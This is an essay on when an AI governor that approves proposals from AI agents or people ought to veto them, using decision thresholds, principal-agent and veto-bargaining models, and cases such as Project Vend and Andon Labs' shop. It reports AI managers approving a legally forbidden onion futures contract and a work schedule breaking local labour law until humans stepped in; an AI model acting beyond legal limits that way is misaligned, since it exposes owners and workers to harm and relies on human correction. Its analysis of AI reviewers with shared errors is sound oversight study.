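# Should an AI Governor Veto Proposals From Those It Governs?

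## What an AI governor decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI governor is an AI system that must approve a proposal before it takes effect. Proposals may come from people or from AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with some independence. Most decisions are small. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a £40 order never arrived and asks for a refund. The AI agent that answers customers has no authority to pay, so it sends the request to the AI manager above it, which has to answer.

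Companies already build AI governors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop whose AI shopkeeper kept asking to treat customers leniently and needed approval from its AI manager, Seymour Cash, for every financial decision. A refund meant losing all the revenue from the sale. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, lists refund approval among the tasks better suited to an AI agent than to a fixed set of rules, because it depends on exceptions and context.

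In the refund case, the manager is the governor. The governed include the agent that sent the request and the customer, who is affected by the decision but never addresses the manager. The shop's owner is the principal, the person or body for whom both the agent and the manager act. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) takes this vocabulary from economics and political science, where the principal holds the objective and the agent has some discretion in pursuing it. The governor also has discretion, so the owner has to worry about how both the agent and the manager use theirs.

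### The possible answers

If the manager approves, the request takes effect as written and £40 leaves the account. The manager can also amend the request, for example by issuing £40 of store credit instead of cash, and the amended version then takes effect instead of the agent's. A governor that can amend is more powerful than one that can only refuse, because it can replace a proposal with whichever version it prefers.

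If the governor returns a request for revision, nobody is paid yet. The governor gives a reason ("attach the courier's tracking record"), and the agent may submit the request again. If the governor rejects the request, nobody is paid and the decision is final. Symbolica, a company that sells software for building agents, lists the reviewer's choices as approve, edit or reject with feedback, which doesn't clearly distinguish returning a request from rejecting it. The difference matters a good deal to the customer because it determines whether the agent may come back with better evidence.

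The manager can also escalate a decision to a higher authority, usually a person. OpenAI recommends human oversight for actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high in stakes, such as large refunds, at least until the agent has earned some confidence. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop. According to Luna's account in *On Running a Real Business*, it approved orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules without human sign-off, but took broken tools and strategic uncertainties to what it calls the Board.

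When a governor escalates a proposal, somebody has to settle what happens to it while the higher authority decides. In Ali's experiments, a reviewing model could retain, replace or escalate another model's decision. An escalated decision stayed in force, so escalation had the same immediate effect as approval. A shop would more likely hold the money until a person had reviewed the proposal, which would make escalation a temporary refusal.

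India's constitution gives a human governor similar options. Under Article 200, a bill passed by a state legislature goes to the state's governor for assent. The Supreme Court of India held in *Special Reference No. 1 of 2025* (2025) that the governor may assent, reserve the bill for the President, or withhold assent and return the bill with comments. The governor may not withhold assent without returning the bill. If the legislature passes the bill again, the governor cannot withhold assent a second time but can still reserve it for the President. Silence does not count as assent, and if a governor delays for a long time without explanation, the court can order a decision without dictating which one.

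A refusal that stops a proposal is a veto. It is final if nobody can reverse it, like the veto of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. It is suspensive if it only delays the proposal or if someone can override it, like the Indian governor's power to return a bill. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, imagines AI agents that run online communities under constitutions their members write. A supermajority vote could override such an agent, so any veto it held would be suspensive. A suspensive veto can still defeat a proposal that people need urgently, because the delay can be long. The French constitution of 1791 gave Louis XVI one that the legislature needed four to six years to overcome.

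Advice is weaker than either kind of veto, but advice and a veto can be worded identically. "Do not pay this refund" is a veto if it blocks the payment, and advice if the agent can pay anyway. Ali makes this point about reviewers in general: a system's designers may let a reviewer advise, reject on specified grounds or replace any decision, and the same recommendation can lead to different outcomes under each rule. An AI that casts one vote among many, as AI voters do in some online organisations, is likewise not a governor, because the other voters can outvote it.

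### Who proposes, and who bears the result

The governed can be AI agents, people or a mixture. Fortune (2026) describes a mixture at Andon Labs' businesses, where a lead agent acts as chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, and also recruits human staff for the physical work. A sub-agent's refund request serves the same owner the governor serves, so apart from the customer, a refusal can harm only the owner. A human employee who asks for a day off has a life outside the shop, so a refusal can harm the employee too. The employee's job can also be at stake. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on an AI manager's first dismissal of an employee at a San Francisco store.

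It also matters whom a proposal affects. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an article on Andon Labs' AI managers, describes a leave request that Luna approved. An employee wanted the next day off for a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other staff, but nobody could swap. The employee then offered to drop the request, but Luna insisted on granting the leave, and the shop stayed shut for a day. That approval hurt the owner and anyone who came to buy something.

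Another employee, who was saving for a car, asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed. Local law forbids working seven days in a row, and Luna withdrew the approval only after the researchers stepped in. The request mostly concerned the employee's own time and health, but it also affected others. Andon Labs is the legal employer and would have been held responsible for the breach, and limits on working hours also protect colleagues who would otherwise feel pressed to match the keenest person on the rota. Few proposals affect only the proposer. Still, a request like this affects others far less than closing the shop does, and a governor's standing to refuse it is much less obvious.

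### Two errors and a threshold

A governor makes a wrongful approval when it approves a proposal it should have stopped, such as a refund to a customer who in fact received the parcel. It makes a wrongful veto when it stops a proposal that should have gone ahead, such as a refund to a customer whose parcel really was lost. A wrongful veto is usually harder to notice afterwards, because the accounts show a fraudulent payment but not a customer who shops elsewhere without complaining.

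Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows this for firms whose honest but fallible managers choose among good and bad projects. To illustrate the model, suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Requiring two reviewers to approve a project, instead of one, cuts the share of bad projects approved from 30% to 9% but raises the share of good projects rejected from 20% to 36%. If approval from either of the two is enough, only 4% of good projects are rejected, but 51% of bad ones are approved.

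When an agent screens customers' claims under a governor, both must approve a claim. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring a second approval is worthwhile when the projects on which the two reviewers would disagree lose money on average. This is more likely when bad projects are common or when a bad one loses far more than a good one earns. The calculation assumes that the reviewers err independently. An agent and a governor built on the same language model may well share mistakes, in which case the second review catches fewer bad proposals than the calculation predicts.

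For a single proposal there is a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is bad, *L* the cost of a wrongful approval and *G* the cost of a wrongful veto. Approving costs *p* × *L* on average, since the loss arises only if the proposal is bad. Rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × *G* on average, since something is lost only if the proposal was good. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*,

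and moving the terms in *p* to one side gives

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Medical decision theory has a rule of the same form, though doctors have not used it widely. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a physician who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if rejection replaces treatment, *L* replaces *B* and *G* replaces *H*.

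Suppose a customer who opened an account yesterday requests a £360 refund. The shop will never recover the money if the claim is false, and a wrongful veto would lose a customer worth about £40 in future profit. *L* is nine times *G*, the threshold is 40/400, and the manager should reject the refund if the chance of a false claim is above 10%. For the original £40 refund, with the same £40 of future profit at risk, *L* and *G* are equal, the threshold is 40/80, and the manager should reject only if the chance is above 50%.

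Suppose the manager puts the chance of a false claim at 15% in both cases. Rejecting either refund costs £34 on average. Approving the large one costs £54, so the manager should reject it, but approving the small one costs only £6, so the manager should pay it. An approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a manager is careless or rigorous, because it depends on what the errors cost and how many bad proposals arrive.

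The rule also works backwards, so the threshold at which someone acts shows how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. By the same reasoning, a governor that pays claims it rates 40% likely to be false is treating a wrongful approval as at most one and a half times as bad as a wrongful veto. An owner who thinks a wrongful approval is nine times as bad can see the mismatch without knowing how the model works.

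### What the threshold leaves out

The formula allows only approval or rejection, but a governor often has five options. Faced with the £360 claim, the manager could pay £40 now and the rest once the courier confirms the loss, which reduces *L* and may end the dispute. Amendment also carries a risk. Ali divides proposals into those that are correct, those that break a binding requirement, and those that comply but fall short of the best option. A reviewer who can replace proposals can improve the last group, but can also make a correct proposal worse by changing it, which a reviewer limited to approving or rejecting cannot do.

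Djulbegovic and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where the doctor has no further test to order, but a governor can usually get more information by returning the request or escalating it. Using the figures above, with a 15% chance of a false claim, the better of the two answers to the £360 request still costs £34 on average, so a check that always found the truth would be worth up to roughly £34. For the £40 request, it would be worth up to £6, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of most people's working time. OpenAI's advice to send large refunds to a person fits these figures.

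Checking takes time, and the threshold doesn't account for the harm delay causes. Sah and Stiglitz say that their model leaves out time and communication, among other things, and that it ignores how the projects an organisation tends to adopt affect the mix of projects it sees. That last omission may matter most for a governor that answers thousands of requests. If customers learn that every claim under £50 succeeds, they will submit more false ones, and the *p* that justified paying such claims will no longer be accurate. Repeated wrongful vetoes discourage valid requests. Employees stop asking for leave they ought to have, and because they never ask, the governor's record contains no error.

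The threshold also leaves out who has the right to decide, because it adds up losses as though they all fell on one party. In the case of the employee who wanted to work through May, much of *G* was the employee's own loss, and so was part of *L*. A governor could estimate both figures correctly and still have no right to choose for the employee. In this case, the law had already taken the choice away from both of them.

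There are four positions on how an AI governor should use its power. It could approve proposals by default and refuse only in exceptional cases, or it could test each proposal and expect to refuse many. It could also veto only on grounds stated in advance, or leave the final decision to people or to those it governs.

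## The case for approving by default

An AI manager that approves by default refuses a £40 refund only if something about it is odd enough to justify refusal. It doesn't judge whether the refund is the best use of the money. There are serious arguments for this policy. Proposers know things the governor doesn't, and people have some claim to live under rules they wrote themselves. A governor that often overrules people may also end up with fewer proposals worth approving.

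### Local knowledge

The classic argument about local knowledge is Hayek's 1945 essay against central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek concedes that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but argues that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle half the day, a colleague's unused skill, or a steamer sailing with a half-empty hold. A planner relies on statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality and so omit the details that would settle a particular decision. Hayek concludes that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

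Groups of AI agents often fit this picture. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines systems in which each sub-agent works from its own local context and the agent in charge sees only what the sub-agents produce. But this gap is a design choice. The shop's owner could pass the whole customer conversation to the manager, which would read it in seconds. No planner in 1945 could have gathered local knowledge this way. When everything the proposer knows is already text, all that remains of Hayek's argument is that reading it twice takes extra work. The argument still holds for human proposers, who know many things that nobody writes down, such as which colleague is close to quitting.

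Hayek also had in mind people's ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Luna could have had every fact about the May rota and still not known how much the employee wanted the car.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Mayhew and Fleming, 2026) describes a Stanford class that tested how well an AI agent can learn to vote as its owner would. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. Each student then explained their thinking to a personal agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The software added what they said to the agent's instructions without retraining the model. When the agents voted on the same ten proposals, they matched their owners 62% of the time.

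Coin flips would have matched 50% of the owners' votes, which is an easy benchmark to beat. If most of the class leaned the same way on most proposals, an agent that knew nothing about its owner and voted like a typical student would also have beaten it. Hall and colleagues don't report that comparison. Two agents did match their owners on all ten votes. One owner had asked her agent for the questions it thought she would find hardest, and the other had told the agent to argue back. Thirty coin-flipping agents would produce two or more perfect scores only about once in 2,500 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but two cases can't establish that these methods work.

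In a later session, the agents joined a mock legislature with a hundred tokens each and could trade votes for tokens on three divisive proposals, while the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against its owner on every proposal, another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, and many bought votes they already had. Hall and colleagues concluded that an agent needs to know how strongly its owner feels and what the owner would trade away, and that almost none of theirs did. Hayek thought only individuals could rank these ends.

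A governor that knew people this well and vetoed whatever it guessed they would oppose would misjudge their wishes in more than a third of cases. Stronger models would probably do better. But when a person makes the proposal, the governor doesn't need to guess, because an employee who asks for Friday off has already said what they want. When an AI agent submits a proposal on someone's behalf, though, the proposal is the agent's guess at what that person wants, and a governor that approves by default also approves the agent's mistakes.

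### Rules people write for themselves

Suppose the residents of a block of flats vote to allow music until midnight, and an AI governor has to approve changes to the house rules. The governor may have good evidence that an earlier limit would suit them better. The residents can answer that they wrote the rule, they live under it and they can repeal it. This is a moral claim about autonomy, so unlike Hayek's argument, it would hold even if the governor were right about what suits them.

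The claim covers only people who make rules for themselves. It's hard to see how it would benefit a group of AI agents. In an earlier experiment by Hall, Claude-based agents shared a limited pool of tokens and wrote their own constitution as they went. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under two hundred words to almost ten thousand, and the agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedure. A governor that approved every amendment out of respect for self-government would not have helped anyone.

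### Aghion and Tirole's model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a precise model of the argument about discouragement. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A board that signs whatever its chief executive brings has formal authority but very little real authority.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. At the start all the candidates look alike, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick blind. The superior's favourite project would earn her *B*. The subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit *b*, such as easier work or better career prospects. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets α*B* on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far his choice suits her. If hers goes ahead, he gets β*b* on average.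 (An AI governor stands in for an owner, so *B* would be the owner's gain.)

Both of them investigate. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate's expected payoff is therefore

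*E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*),

where *g*(*e*) is what his effort costs him. His effort doesn't appear in the first term, because his work changes nothing when the superior already knows. He keeps working harder until the extra gain equals the extra cost:

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

As *E* rises, the left side shrinks. Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so *e* must fall to make the two sides equal again. The subordinate therefore puts less effort into gathering information when the superior is better informed.

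If *b* = 1 and *g* = *e*²/2, then *g*′(*e*) = *e*, and *e* = 1 − *E*. The chance that at least one of them finds a project is 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) = 1 − *E*(1 − *E*). That is 0.84 when *E* is 0.2, 0.75 when *E* is 0.5, and 0.84 when *E* is 0.8. A superior who raises her effort from 0.2 to 0.5 ends up with fewer projects, because the extra she learns doesn't make up for what her subordinate stops learning.

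The superior won't regard the two 0.84s as equally good. At *E* = 0.8 she mostly gets her own favourite, and at *E* = 0.2 she mostly gets his. But paying attention also takes effort. If that effort lowers her payoff by *E*²/2 and *B* = 1, her net payoff is *E* + α(1 − *E*)² − *E*²/2, and its slope in *E* is (1 − *E*)(1 − 2α). When α is above one half, the slope is negative and she does best by committing never to look. When α is below one half, she should look as hard as she can. The result is all-or-nothing only because the assumed effort curves are so simple. Still, it suggests that the case for default approval is strongest when the parties mostly want the same thing and checking takes about as much effort as proposing.

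It is hard for a human boss to commit to not examining her subordinates' proposals, because she will overrule people whenever she happens to know better. Aghion and Tirole's solution is to give her too many subordinates to study each one's projects. The subordinates work harder because they know she can't. An owner could get the same effect from an AI governor much more simply, by capping the computing time it may spend on each request.

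### Why approve without knowing?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which they call rubber-stamping. This is rational because refusing earns her nothing and choosing a project herself risks the disaster, while approving earns her a positive payoff, α*B*.

This reasoning assumes that the subordinate's favourite proposal never leaves his superior worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole say that if one of the serious candidates would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate has shown that his proposal isn't that one, even if she doesn't know which one it is. Similarly, an AI manager that can't tell whether a parcel arrived can ask for the courier's tracking record before it pays.

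The same assumption limits what we can conclude from the model about vetoes. In the model, a superior overrules a subordinate by replacing the subordinate's project with another. A superior who could only reject projects would never do so, because the subordinate's favourite is always better for the superior than doing nothing. So the discouragement comes from the power to amend or replace proposals, and a governor that could only approve or reject them might not cause it.

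Aghion and Tirole also say that, other things equal, a superior should fully hand over decisions that matter a great deal to the subordinate and little to her. Their examples include clothes and hairstyles. For other decisions, they suggest that a patient superior can build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters, accepting their choices on smaller ones even when she knows of a better option. An AI manager that followed this advice would deliberately approve some requests it disagreed with, which is different from approving requests it hasn't reviewed.

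All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole themselves describe their supporting cases, about companies such as Du Pont and General Motors, as anecdotal.

### Whether AI agents become discouraged

The subordinate in the model works because he hopes to get his way. It's far from clear that AI agents work for that reason. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect on their performance.

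In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks of the kind people give personal assistants. Wording the prompt as an incentive made no detectable difference. Giving the agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. For an AI agent, *e* therefore seems more like a budget set by somebody else than a choice the agent makes. If the owner sets it, a refusal by the governor needn't lower it.

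Neither experiment involved refusals. Answering the question requires an experiment in which a governor refuses one group of agents often and another rarely, followed by a comparison of what the two groups propose afterwards. No published experiment seems to have done this. Refusals couldn't discourage an agent that starts each request with no memory of the last one. For agents that do keep a record, the closest evidence is mixed.

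Some evidence suggests that AI proposers are too persistent. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, had three openly available models improve a phone-operating agent by choosing from a catalogue of 40 edits. Although the models could see a record of what had already failed, between 28% and 63% of their valid proposals repeated a combination that the test had already scored. When one sentence stated which edits had been tried and rejected, models proposed rejected edits less often, by 16 percentage points, than when they saw a neutral list of the same edits. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a record of a failed action made small models more likely to repeat it. By contrast, *Agon* (2026), an account of an automated research system, reports that the system stopped trying after repeated failures, which it calls "learned helplessness", and wasted a whole night of computing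 time. In all of these cases, the negative feedback came from a test or a failed attempt, not from a superior who disagreed.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) studies a setup closer to a real governor. Teams of AI agents wrote market reports on 43 laptops. For each laptop, one report came from a team whose AI manager could send work back at most twice, and another came from a team whose manager could only comment. The managers who could send work back used 51.5% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), and a panel of five AI judges rated their reports less useful and less clearly written.

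Before any revision, the writers under a manager with authority produced text much like the other team's. When they revised work the manager had sent back, they typically kept about 88% of the draft and added more words such as "may" and "could". This increase in hedging was measured by counting words, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The evidence that the revisions made the reports worse comes mainly from the AI judges, since two human raters who compared 20 pairs split almost evenly.

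Refusals may make AI proposals vaguer without reducing their number. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) summarises a related economic theory, published by Prendergast in 1993, in which subordinates whose boss judges them subjectively learn to report what the boss already believes. If proposers did the same, an AI governor would receive many proposals but learn little from them, and its approval rate would rise.

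Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when it can verify a fault, such as a missing section. This recommendation supports default approval where quality is a matter of opinion, as does Ali's finding that reviewing models sometimes replaced correct decisions with wrong ones. The recommendation does not support approving claims by default when the governor could easily check them.

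### When the proposer has many options

A proposal is rarely the only one its author could have made. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable options and puts one forward. In the paper's example, an option worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the approver, and *x* averages 1. A random option would therefore benefit both on average, but the proposer picks the one he likes best. With three options, his favorite is worth 1.83 to him on average, which leaves the approver slightly better off than doing nothing. With four, it is worth 2.08, and the approver loses on average. An approver who can never judge the proposals she receives should therefore approve if the proposer has three options to choose from, but refuse if he has four.

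Suppose there are eight options and the approver can judge the proposal a quarter of the time. If she always approved the proposals she can't judge, the proposer would too often propose options that suit only himself. If she always refused them, he would propose only options that suit both of them, and refusing would be a mistake. The only stable outcome lies in between. The proposer is behaving well in about 84% of proposals, but the approver approves only about 17% of those she can't judge. Both would do better if someone drew the option at random.

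This is a limit on approval by default, and it applies with some force to AI agents, which can generate dozens of versions of a plan and submit one. It matters less the more closely the proposer's interests match the owner's. A supplier's sales agent has a strong reason to cherry-pick, while a refund agent with no stake of its own has little.

Ali and colleagues also find that an approver's ability to scrutinise proposals can make the proposer work harder, the opposite of Aghion and Tirole's result. The difference seems to come from what an informed superior does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she replaces the subordinate's proposal with her own favourite, so the subordinate's work is wasted. In Ali and colleagues' model, she approves anything that leaves her better off, so good work is more likely to be rewarded. If that is right, a governor can check proposals closely without discouraging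 the people who make them, provided it doesn't rewrite the ones that pass.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

The main objection to default approval is that the governed may harm other people. The residents who want music until midnight wrote the rule and know how it will affect their own evenings, but the music may also disturb the family across the street, who had no vote. Aghion and Tirole's model includes only the gains of the superior and the subordinate, so a project that suited both would count as a success even if it poisoned a river.

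Defenders of the position can answer much of this by making an exception for proposals that affect outsiders. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms usually leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but keep central control of decisions that affect the rest of the company, such as advertising or bargaining with unions. The exception is consistent with the case for deference, because the residents know little about their neighbours' sleep and their right to make their own rules doesn't extend to making rules for other people.

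Hayek thought prices solved the problem of knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, because the higher price makes them use less. An employee who asks for a day off doesn't pay for the owner's loss when the shop closes, but the owner could create a substitute for a price, for instance by giving the staff a fixed number of closing days a year to use as they like. The governor could then approve each request without weighing the owner's loss. This works only where someone can put a figure on the cost and charge it to the right people.

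The governor could also approve a proposal and reverse the decision later. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior steps in afterwards if the damage is large. The governor could allow music until midnight for a month and see whether the neighbours complain. This wouldn't work for a proposal to fell the trees between the two buildings, because felling them can't be undone.

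The difficulty with approving by default is that the governor must first read each proposal for harm to outsiders, because proposers have little reason to mention such harm and may not know of it. The residents' governor can ratify almost anything that affects only the building, but it still has to check whether music will disturb the neighbours. The owner can't easily escape responsibility by having the governor skip this step. Aghion and Tirole cite a legal view that a principal with the power to intervene should answer for harm to third parties when the agent can't pay the damages, and an AI agent usually has no money. In a business where nearly every proposal affects a customer or a neighbour, the exception may cover most of the work.

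## The case for a governor that refuses

If a governor must read every proposal for harm to outsiders anyway, it might as well be ready to refuse. On this view, the owner learns something from an approval only if the governor could have refused. Suppose 15% of the refund claims that reach an AI manager are false. If the manager approves everything, 15% of the approved claims are also false, and the owner learns nothing from the approval. If it approves 90% of honest claims and 40% of false ones, it still makes many mistakes, but only about 7% of the approved claims are false, roughly half the original rate.

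This kind of governor doesn't have to refuse often, but unlike one that rubber-stamps proposals, it has to examine each one with refusal as a possible outcome.

### Outsiders, shared budgets and responsibility

Supporters of a governor that refuses think harm to outsiders is the usual case, because most proposals in a business or a town use something that also belongs to others. Defenders of default approval treat such harm, such as late music that disturbs the family across the street, as an exception.

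Shared budgets show why a governor should be able to refuse proposals. Suppose ten AI agents draw on one promotional budget of £1,000, and each asks for £200. Each request may be sensible, but together they come to twice the budget. An agent that sees only its own customers can't know this and has no reason to ask for less. The governor sees all ten requests, so it can refuse some of them to keep the total within the budget.

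The other reason to let a governor refuse proposals is that it can then be held responsible for the ones it approves. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron describes what political scientists call a blame game, which American presidents sometimes face. The opposing party in Congress sends the president a popular bill he dislikes, often just before an election, and he must either accept a policy he opposes or veto it and lose popularity. The tactic works only because he is free to refuse, which makes the outcome partly his doing. Similarly, an owner can ask a governor why it approved a fraudulent refund only if the governor could have refused it.

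An AI governor's approval can record what the governor checked and why it was satisfied, though the owner remains responsible. An approval given without a real check may do harm, because staff who trust it may stop checking for themselves.

### How a veto changes what gets proposed

A veto can matter even if nobody ever uses it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. In the model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a single figure, and voters must either accept it or fall back on a sum fixed by law. The official proposes the largest figure that a majority will accept over the fallback.

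The same logic applies to an AI agent that asks its manager for a weekly allowance for goodwill payments to customers. Suppose the allowance is now £100. The manager thinks £200 would be best, the agent wants £400, and each prefers amounts closer to its own figure. If the agent could decide alone, it would choose £400. If the manager has a veto, it will accept anything from £100 to £300, because £300 is no further from £200 than £100 is. The agent therefore asks for £300 and the manager approves. The veto has reduced the allowance from £400 to £300 a week, even though the manager never refused a request.

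*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) covers, among other cases, a subordinate's proposal to a superior. It shows that when both sides know each other's preferences, vetoes never happen, so we can't infer the power of the veto from the number of vetoes.

The veto is also weaker than it looks. The manager is no better off at £300 than it was at £100, so the agent gets the whole gain from the change. Refusing repeatedly wouldn't help, because each side knows the other's preferences and the agent would make the same offer each time. A manager that could amend the proposal would change the figure to £200, but in Aghion and Tirole's model that power discourages subordinates from looking for good proposals.

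The outcome depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If the allowance started at zero, the manager would accept anything up to £400, and the agent would get all it wanted. If it started at £180, the agent could get no more than £220. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, the worse the status quo, the greater the threat the proposer holds over the voters. They draw what they call a seemingly perverse conclusion, that voters can be better off when the official may raise some tax without asking them. By the same reasoning, an owner who let the agent spend £180 a week without approval would end up paying £220, instead of the £400 they would pay if they demanded approval for every pound.

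Refusals happen only if the agent is unsure what the manager will accept. In the example of the £100 allowance, the manager might be strict, preferring £150 and accepting up to £200, or lenient, preferring £250 and accepting up to £400. If the agent asks for £200, it will get it. If it asks for £400, a lenient manager will agree, but a strict one will refuse and the allowance will stay at £100. The gamble is worth taking unless the chance that the manager is strict is above two thirds. A manager known to be lenient therefore attracts inflated requests.

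This gives the manager a reason to look stricter than it is. Cameron and McCarty describe strategic vetoes, in which a president rejects a bill he prefers to no bill, to try to get a better one next time. An owner could instruct an AI governor to do the same. But the governor would then be making wrongful vetoes on purpose, and they would be wasted if the agent didn't remember its previous request.

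American experience fits the theory fairly well. Cameron, whose essay draws on his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), counts 434 presidential vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of all the bills Congress passed, but up to 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. Under divided government, veto threats were extremely common and seem to have won concessions. When Congress passed an important bill again after a veto, it usually made some concessions. Cameron also points out that every president has had the veto, so there is no comparison to draw on and its overall effect on legislation remains an open question.

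### Seymour Cash's record

A similar gap limits what we can learn from the most detailed account of an AI manager with a veto. In the first phase of Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, ran the office shop alone and lost money, partly by handing out discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic put an AI manager, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Seymour set sales targets, announced a minimum margin of 50%, and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It approved roughly 89% of these requests, denying more than a hundred and granting about eight times as many.

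After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount usually gives up only part of the price, while a refund or a credit gives up all of it. Seymour seems to have restricted the cheaper form of leniency while still allowing two more expensive ones. Each refund may have looked reasonable by itself, but a weekly limit on all concessions would have forced Seymour to notice the total.

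Refusals alone probably don't explain the fall in discounts. Seymour turned down about one request in nine, which isn't enough to remove four fifths of the discounts unless most of its refusals were of discounts. Claudius may have stopped proposing discounts it expected Seymour to reject, as the bargaining models predict. It may also have been following better instructions, since Anthropic says improved prompts helped curb unwise discounts.

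Seymour also approved things it should have stopped. An engineer asked for a contract that would fix the January price of a large quantity of onions. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. Claudius saw no problem either. Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the deal. A second reviewer is meant to catch such mistakes, but in this case a person had to do it.

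The shop did become profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic gives Seymour little of the credit and says the business may have succeeded in spite of its manager. One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but also more realistic. Seymour and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Seymour failed partly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

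It's hard to say how much of this Seymour caused. Anthropic also switched to newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and opened shops in New York and London. Some of the extra refunds may have come from extra sales. The customers, Anthropic employees who had enjoyed trying to trick the shop, also grew tired of pressing for deals. There was no comparison shop with all these changes but without a manager.

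No one independently judged each request, so some of the hundred or so denials may have been wrong, and most of the eight hundred or so approvals may have been right. Project Vend comes close to testing a real governor because it involved real money and real customers. It is good evidence that an AI manager can refuse often and still let costly mistakes through, but it can't show whether the shop needed a manager that refused more.

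### When the governor shares the agent's mistakes

Anthropic's explanation raises the more general question of what a second reviewer adds. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) use "hierarchy" for an arrangement in which both reviewers must approve a project, and "polyarchy" for one in which either approval is enough. A polyarchy resembles a market, where a project that one firm rejects can go to another. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

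Suppose two reviewers each independently pass 90% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. A hierarchy, where both must approve, passes 81% of the good proposals and 16% of the bad. A polyarchy, where either can approve, passes 99% of the good and 64% of the bad.

Adding an AI manager above a refund agent therefore stops 24% of false claims and turns away 9% of honest ones. If 15% of claims are false and each error costs £40, the manager's review saves about £1.44 per claim and loses about £3.06, so the shop would be better off without it. If claims are for £360 and a wrongful veto still costs £40, the review saves about £12.96 per claim and loses the same £3.06, so the manager is worth having.

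These figures hold only if the two reviewers err independently. If they make exactly the same errors, the pair approves 90% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, the same as the agent alone.

Real models fall somewhere in between, and several studies suggest that their errors overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would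 have given the same one.

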